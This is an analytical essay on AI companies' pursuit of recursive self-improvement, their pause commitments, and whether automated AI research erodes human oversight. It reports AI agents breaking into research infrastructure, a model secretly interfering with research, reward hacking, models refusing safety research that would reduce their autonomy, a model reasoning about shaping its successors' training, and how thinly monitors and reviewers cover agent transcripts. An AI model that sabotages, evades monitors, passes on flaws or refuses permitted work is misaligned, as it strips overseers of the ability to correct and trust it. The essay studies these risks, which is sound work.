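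A large company could slow its work on RSI and still sell chatbots, but a start-up founded to pursue RSI would be slowing the only work its investors funded. Anthropic's conditions for a pause require several countries to take part, and an agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

### More than 1,000 employees ask for a way to slow down

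In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark reports that it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It therefore asks for the ability to slow down, but doesn't say whether or when to do so.

A copy of the signatures from July 28, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 people:

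| Employer | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Clark later put the total at about 1,337. The early signers included Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer, and the chief scientists of Meta's AI division and of the start-up Thinking Machines. Rohin Shah also signed. He doubts that training gives models long-term goals by default, which would be one route to a takeover, but that doubt is compatible with wanting a way to slow AI development.

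Nearly a quarter of the signers, 267 people, stayed anonymous. Some may have thought signing publicly could harm their careers, even though their own executives had done so.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit for the letter to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and calls the rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it a conspiracy theory. It interprets the stance of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as a political calculation more than outright opposition.

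The list is good evidence that concern is common inside these companies, at least among those who chose to sign. But it is weak evidence of what the companies will do, because signing didn't oblige anyone to change any project, and several signers already had the authority to slow their own company's research. By asking the government for help, they implied that they didn't think they could use that authority alone.

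### Commitments a company can rewrite

Anthropic once had a stronger commitment than the one in its June essay. In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. The June essay contains the best argument for such a change. It holds that a pause by one laboratory could begin immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint one, because it would mainly change who is in front. That is correct for a long pause and wrong for a short one. If rivals carry on at the same speed, a pause delays the most advanced AI in the world by

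$$\text{delay} = \min(\text{length of pause},\ \text{company's lead})$$

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for two months, it is still a month ahead, and the frontier advances two months later than it would have. If it pauses for six, the rival passes it after three, and the other three months don't directly delay the frontier any further. So the leading company can always delay the frontier somewhat by pausing alone. According to Karpf, Anthropic was in the lead in September.

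The formula leaves out some effects that favor a pause and some that count against it. Rivals often learn from the leader's products, so they might slow down too, and a pause could shame them into pausing themselves. But a leader that pauses now gives up a lead it could use later, when the models are more dangerous and a few months of safety work might do more good. Anthropic could reasonably prefer to save its lead until then. In that case it would help to know in advance what would make the company use it, and dropping a promise to pause makes that harder to know.

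The companies' remaining commitments to slow or stop development are conditional. Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down if others verifiably did, but says the means of verifying this don't exist yet. OpenAI's commitment is unilateral but vaguer. OpenAI promises to respond to unacceptable risks in ways that include slowing or stopping development, and it decides which risks are unacceptable. Its more specific rating system calls for safeguards but doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. It tightened security around the model and began releasing it within about a month.

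### Where the computing goes

Computing power is an AI company's scarcest resource, so how the company allocates it should reveal its priorities better than an essay can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives outside estimates of the total computing power that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI business each use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Those totals don't show how much goes to safety research.

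Anthropic has begun to publish its own figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) highlights the most striking figure. The 26 percent depends heavily on what counts as leading, but if Anthropic keeps the definition fixed, the trend will be informative.

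Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That would be considerably better than the access METR and Redwood Research got at OpenAI, where they had six days in an office and could not search the systems. Anthropic adds that it expects its numbers would shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace, which suggests that Amodei's call had not yet changed them much.

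Even a published safety share would need careful reading. Suppose a company uses 5% of its 100,000 chips for safety research, then doubles its chips and cuts the share to 4%. Safety research now has 8,000 chips instead of 5,000. The company can report a 60% increase, while a critic can point out that the chips used for everything else grew from 95,000 to 192,000. They would also disagree about what counts as safety research. Pachocki notes that training models on people's ratings, one of the main advances in alignment, was also key to building the first useful AI assistants. A company could count that work as safety, product development, or both.

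Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but he says the company doesn't because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. Two days after he said this, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which took 10,000 copies of a general model about a century of combined agent time. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, since OpenAI didn't train the model specially for mathematics, but it does show that the company isn't devoting all its resources to alignment.

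### When safety cost OpenAI time

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Most of the Astra-class experiments it ran before August 7 tested the new security measures. Some other work stayed on hold after the pause ended.

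The pause was a setback for OpenAI, and the company deserves some credit for describing it in detail. But the pause is ambiguous evidence of how OpenAI weighs safety against speed. Agents had broken into the systems it needed for training, and another company had already disclosed the attack on its own servers, so a business that cared only about profit would probably have paused to repair the damage too.

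What happened next is more revealing. When OpenAI restricted Astra further on August 7, the model's share of the chips went elsewhere. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and the computing for other models rose by 17.2%, replacing about 85% of what Astra had lost. If *a* was Astra's earlier allocation and *b* was everyone else's, then

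$$0.172\,b \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx 2.9\,a$$

Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of this computing, but the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers who couldn't use the restricted model switched to other work.

OpenAI rightly concludes from this that chips don't sit idle when a company restricts a project, so anyone who wants to slow AI down has to ask what the chips will be used for instead. Moving them to other models may still have made things safer, because those models were presumably less capable of breaking into systems. But if the freed chips go to experiments that improve the next generation of models, restricting the most dangerous current model could do little to delay the next dangerous one.

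Anthropic's decisions to discard three days of training and to freeze changes to its training environments, described earlier, are slightly better evidence of its priorities, because no outside victim had forced it to act and it could have convinced itself that the faults were minor. But reward hacking also makes models worse at their tasks, so repairing the environments was partly a way to improve the product.

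OpenAI has published long accounts of some failures but stayed quiet about others, so it is hard to know what to conclude when it reports nothing. In September, the same week that OpenAI promised to keep reporting on its progress towards RSI, Kahn wrote that evidence had emerged of another group of its agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident that the company had failed to disclose.

### Sincerity, competition or marketing

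People explain this record in three ways. The companies may mean what they say. They may mean it but feel unable to act on it while rivals press ahead. Or the warnings may be advertising, since a product that could end human control must be very powerful. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Sincere concern | Concern under competitive pressure | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Include details that embarrass the company | Come with calls for rules that bind everyone | Stress how powerful the models are |
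| Pauses | Begin before an incident and last until the problem is solved | Stay short unless rivals pause too | Happen when they are cheap or unavoidable |
| Commitments | Hold when they become costly | Weaken as rivals catch up | Are too vague to break |
| Outside investigators | Can publish what they find | Get access if rivals' investigators do too | See what suits the company |

Some evidence supports the view that the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is marketing. Karpf points out that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Willison suspects that RSI is OpenAI's "new AGI", replacing artificial general intelligence as the company's grand ambition, and notes that OpenAI's September post didn't spell out the abbreviation. Saying that a model helped to build itself is also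 good publicity, and Transformer reports that OpenAI announced its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model that way.

But marketing explains the companies' boasts better than their admissions. Investors might like to hear that a model is dangerously clever, but it is harder to see who would be attracted by the news that OpenAI is losing its best way of checking what its model is doing, or that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Both companies published their worst incidents only after somebody else had made a disclosure, so their reports of the break-ins may not show a willingness to volunteer bad news. That objection doesn't apply in the same way to Pachocki's account of monitoring, although the leaks about OpenAI's models may have pressured him into giving it.

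The rest of the record is hard to explain by sincerity alone. Pachocki says no company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. A company acting on that belief alone would already be planning a slowdown with a date and a condition attached, but OpenAI has instead set a date for the automated researcher.

Competitive pressure best explains the companies' behaviour. It accounts for why executives sign a request for a way to slow AI development while continuing to speed it up, why Anthropic replaced a promise with a condition, and why Pachocki talked about staying at the frontier. It also explains why both companies want binding rules, which would let them slow down without falling behind. But self-interest could produce much the same behaviour, since a company that is ahead might want everyone to slow down so that it keeps its lead. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can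 make the risks worse and asks why the industry should set its own pace.

The rules that each company supports would help to distinguish sincere concern from commercial interest. A limit on the capabilities of the most advanced models would restrict the leading company first, so a leader that campaigns for one is giving something up. Expensive licences and audits for every developer would burden smaller rivals most. If the warnings are mostly advertising for a share sale, they should fade after the sale, when alarming statements can lower the share price. If Amodei means them, Anthropic should be willing to slow down alone for at least as long as its lead allows.

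## Whether automated AI research would weaken human control

An automated AI researcher would have to work for days on open-ended problems and keep going after failures, which is what long-horizon training rewards. It would also work on the systems that train its successors. Suppose a company asks one to raise the next model's score on a safety test. If it has learned to take shortcuts, it might make the test easier instead of making the model safer. The shortcut would then affect the next model, possibly without a security breach to alert anyone.

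In a September paper with an author at Microsoft, Chan and colleagues argue that during an intelligence explosion, people who do less of the research could lose both the chance to find problems and the expertise to recognise them, and misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues argue that human control could weaken without such an explosion. They say companies have already delegated most of the work and much of the checking to AI, and could delegate the decisions next.

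Automated AI research could cause people to lose control of AI in three ways. The research could move faster than people can review it, flaws could pass from one model to the next, and people could come to depend on AI for information about AI.

### Can people keep up with the work?

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Pistillo and colleagues use the company's figures to work out how much of this work people see. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, which is one in every one to two million transcripts overall.

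If the number of flags doubles whenever the number of agents does, a staff that keeps reading 50 transcripts a week sees a share of

$$\frac{50}{100{,}000 \times 2^{d}}$$

after d doublings.

| Doublings | Agents | Flags a week | Share of flags people read | Readings a week needed to keep today's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 100 |
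| 5 | 960,000 | 3.2 million | 1 in 64,000 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 31 million | 102 million | 1 in 2 million | 51,000 |

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run an AI workforce about as large as ten doublings would produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens in a researcher's working day, so it could run about 20 million AI researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models.

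Anthropic could easily read more transcripts than it does. At half an hour each, 50 transcripts take 25 hours, which is less than one person's working week. A hundred full-time reviewers could read 8,000 a week, enough to keep reading today's share until the amount of agent work had doubled seven times. But that might take only about two years at the pace of OpenAI's research organisation, which used 3.1 workdays of agent effort per human workday in mid-August and 5.7 in November.

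Whether people read the right transcripts matters more than what share they read. Suppose the staff can read at most 50 flagged transcripts a week. If 40 of this week's flags are serious and the monitors rank them all at the top, the staff will see every one. If the number of serious cases doubles to 80, the staff will miss at least 30 of them even with a perfect ranking. And if the monitors can't detect a new kind of misbehaviour, they won't flag it, so hiring more people to read flags won't help.

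People also have to act on what they read. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Companies also have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they would finish about five times as fast without the wait.

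A company could test whether review still works by planting flaws in its agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners similarly, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. If a company planted 300 flaws and caught them all, it could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of flaws like those. The test would somewhat overstate how well review works, because an AI trying to hide a flaw may hide it better than the testers did. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for human reviewers, and Anthropic says it didn't evaluate human review extensively.

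### Can flaws pass from one model to the next?

Models already write and filter training data for their successors and grade the successors' work, so a model can pass on a flaw by accident. If a grader fails to detect a certain kind of cheating, the next model can learn to cheat that way, and may also fail to detect it when it becomes the grader.

Suppose each generation's work makes a flaw g times as common, and developers then remove a share d of it. The flaw's frequency changes each generation by a factor of

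$$g(1-d)$$

If g is 1.5, the flaw slowly disappears when developers remove 40% of it each time, but slowly spreads when they remove only 30%. Pistillo and colleagues call the second case a "misalignment cycle" and expect each misaligned successor to be more capable than the last. Developers can't remove a flaw that their tests don't detect, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

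Good behaviour may also carry over from one generation of models to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If so, training honest models now makes a company's later models more likely to be honest.

A model could also try to shape its successors on purpose. To do so, it would have to care about what happens after its current task and understand how training would change later models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs of that understanding in GLM 5.3, the open model that rarely broke rules in the office tests described earlier. In transcripts from Apollo's standard tests, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it considered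 that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. Nothing in the tasks mentioned training, and the researchers hadn't tried to provoke this reasoning.

In these cases, GLM 5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about tests and rewards. OpenAI has seen such thinking become so elaborate by the end of training that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was being tested.

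The finding is more worrying in one respect than the earlier test in which Claude models mislabelled transcripts, because the prompt in that test specified how the models' answers would be used. But the finding concerns only GLM 5.3's reasoning and doesn't show the model altering another model's training.

In a UK AI Security Institute study, Souly and colleagues tested directly for sabotage. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 to help with research inside a simulated AI company. The tasks included writing training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. An AI grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms.

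However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. An open refusal is much safer than sabotage because people can see it and respond. It would still be a problem for a company that had automated its safety research if its AI researchers wouldn't do some of the work.

Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. When allowed to reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. All four models are also about a year old, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did secretly interfere with research in the newer simulated workplace described earlier.

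Whether a model would deliberately pass its goals to a successor depends partly on whether it has long-term goals, which is disputed. A model whose only goal is a high score on its current task has no reason to pass that goal on. The reward-seeking model that Anthropic trained on faulty tasks fits this description. If Rohin Shah is right that training doesn't produce longer-term goals by default, models are unlikely to pass on their goals deliberately. But they could still do so by accident, because a model that cheats while preparing training data can damage the next model even if it has no goals for its successor.

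Developers could test whether models accidentally pass on their flaws by having a flawed model and a sound one each prepare the data and graders for a successor. They would then apply their usual screening and compare the two successors. If both behaved equally well, the risk of losing control this way would look much less serious.

### Can people rely on AI reports about AI?

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), published in September, the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that companies are planning to give up control of AI. She says there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use. She imagines a head of research who is still reading an AI-written report on the next generation of models when another report arrives. In this scenario, two years of work might take two weeks, according to a summary by an AI that nobody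 is sure they can trust. Piper stresses that this would happen if the companies' plans succeeded. She believes the public would try to stop the companies if it understood what they were doing, and she wants governments to regulate them.

The scenario she describes goes further than the companies' stated plans. OpenAI says people would supervise its automated researcher, and at both companies people still set the broad directions and decide when to train or release a model. But if people supervise mostly by reading reports, they may not catch problems that the reports omit or misdescribe.

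Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How alarming this is depends on how often people would have chosen it anyway. With two equally attractive options, for example, they would have picked it half the time.

Using several AI reviewers helps less if they share weaknesses. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, the three together still miss about 5%. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so a second opinion from a different company's model, or from a simple program, may help more than ten from the same model.

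People can sometimes trust work that is too long for them to read. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them full-time. Nobody has to, because a computer checked the final proof. People need only confirm that the theorem is stated correctly and that the checker works.

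Much AI research has no such check. A report that a new model is honest depends on which tests the agents chose, how they interpreted odd results and what they left out. Piper's worry is therefore most serious for safety claims and least serious for claims an engineer can easily test, such as that a new training program runs faster. To measure the danger for major decisions, Pistillo and colleagues propose slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the agents' real ones and counting how often people reject them. If people approve most of the flawed proposals, their authority over those decisions is only formal.

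### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could adapt.

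The 25 were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and of those who accepted, seven had written papers on related subjects, eight came through workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. If worried researchers were four times as likely as others to accept, an evenly split group of invitees would produce the same 20 out of 25. The team also used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories.

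The 25 researchers in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) disagreed about how far automation would go. Of the 21 who gave a clear view of the path ahead, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Sixteen of the 25 expressed some doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

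Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched one supposed obstacle after another disappear, and that academics risked their reputations by discussing the subject. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. The underlying question is whether AI can learn to recognise an important idea before anyone has tested it. Some participants thought this would need a breakthrough, since even experienced scientists do it badly and there is little data to learn from.

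They also disagreed about whether it would be bad for AI to do research without people. Pessimists expected companies to remove people from research once it went better without human oversight. Optimists thought people could still set the goals and enjoy the results. The group was divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One participant pointed out that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. Almost all supported more transparency.

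### Could human institutions slow things down?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments and other institutions to reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

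This argument is strong for most of the economy. If a hospital takes two years to approve a new AI system, its staff and regulators have that long to find faults. Even an extremely capable AI would have to wait for clinical trials, factories and legal permission. Chan and colleagues, who are much more worried, acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of superhuman AI.

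The argument is weaker inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research long before a hospital buys it. The company controls the computers, its staff are used to working with agents, and it gains directly from every delay it removes. The gap on open-ended tasks offers more protection there, because choosing a research direction is one of the most open-ended jobs in the company. Pistillo and colleagues agree that companies have delegated less of their decision-making than of their other work. But by Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If agents become as good at choosing projects as they are at coding, companies will have much less practical reason to keep people in charge.

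### Could automated safety research keep pace?

AI that speeds up capabilities research can also speed up safety research. A company could use thousands of agents to look for flaws in its models, design better monitors and test its safeguards. Anthropic's study of whether weak models can supervise strong ones, described earlier, suggests that agents can already do some of this work cheaply. Chan and colleagues note that attacks and defences could both speed up in computer security. They expect defence to fare worse in biology, because a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

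Safety research may speed up less than other AI research if people have to judge the results. Suppose a project to make training faster takes ten days, and agents can do all of it eight times as fast because a computer checks the result. A safety project also takes ten days, but people spend two of them deciding whether the experiment shows what it seems to show, and agents speed up only the other eight. The first project would then take 1.25 days and the second three. To keep completing the two kinds of project in the same proportion as before, the company would have to run 2.4 times as many safety projects at once for each capability project, and find enough people to judge them.

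Supporters of automated safety research can reply that checking a result is often much easier than producing it. If an agent claims to have found a hidden flaw in a model, people can trigger the flaw without trusting the agent. But a claim that a model has no hidden flaws is far harder to check, and a company needs that claim before giving the model more authority. Automated safety research will therefore be much more reassuring if it produces guarantees that people can verify than if it mainly produces longer lists of problems found and fixed.

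### Does gradual change leave time to correct course?

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Its report describes the view that using AI for research is a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. A research scientist at a leading AI company, who took part in Field and colleagues' study, similarly objected to the idea that self-improvement doesn't exist today but "one day somebody will try it and get it working". He expected gradual change that people could observe.

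When change is gradual, people get warnings while the damage is still limited, and OpenAI and Anthropic acted on some of the warnings they got in 2026. A company that delegates one kind of decision at a time can also find out whether agents make those decisions well before it delegates the next kind.

A company can also lose control gradually, without ever deciding to. Suppose it hands over 5% of the remaining human decisions to AI each month. Each month's change is small, but after two years people make only 29% of the decisions they started with. The overall figure can also hide the most important changes. If AI leads a quarter of the work, it could be leading part of every project or all of a few. Pistillo and colleagues warn that some lines of research could already run almost entirely on AI while the company's average still looks moderate.

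Gradual automation is reassuring only if companies can reverse it. That becomes harder as staff lose practice, as the work becomes too complex to follow and as rivals get faster. OpenAI's two-week pause in July showed that it could still stop part of its training, but not that its staff could take over the research again. A company could test this by regularly having a team continue an important project without agents. The company could still change course if the team could explain the agents' past decisions and make sound new ones, rather than only restart the agents. It could lose this ability without anyone noticing when it happened.
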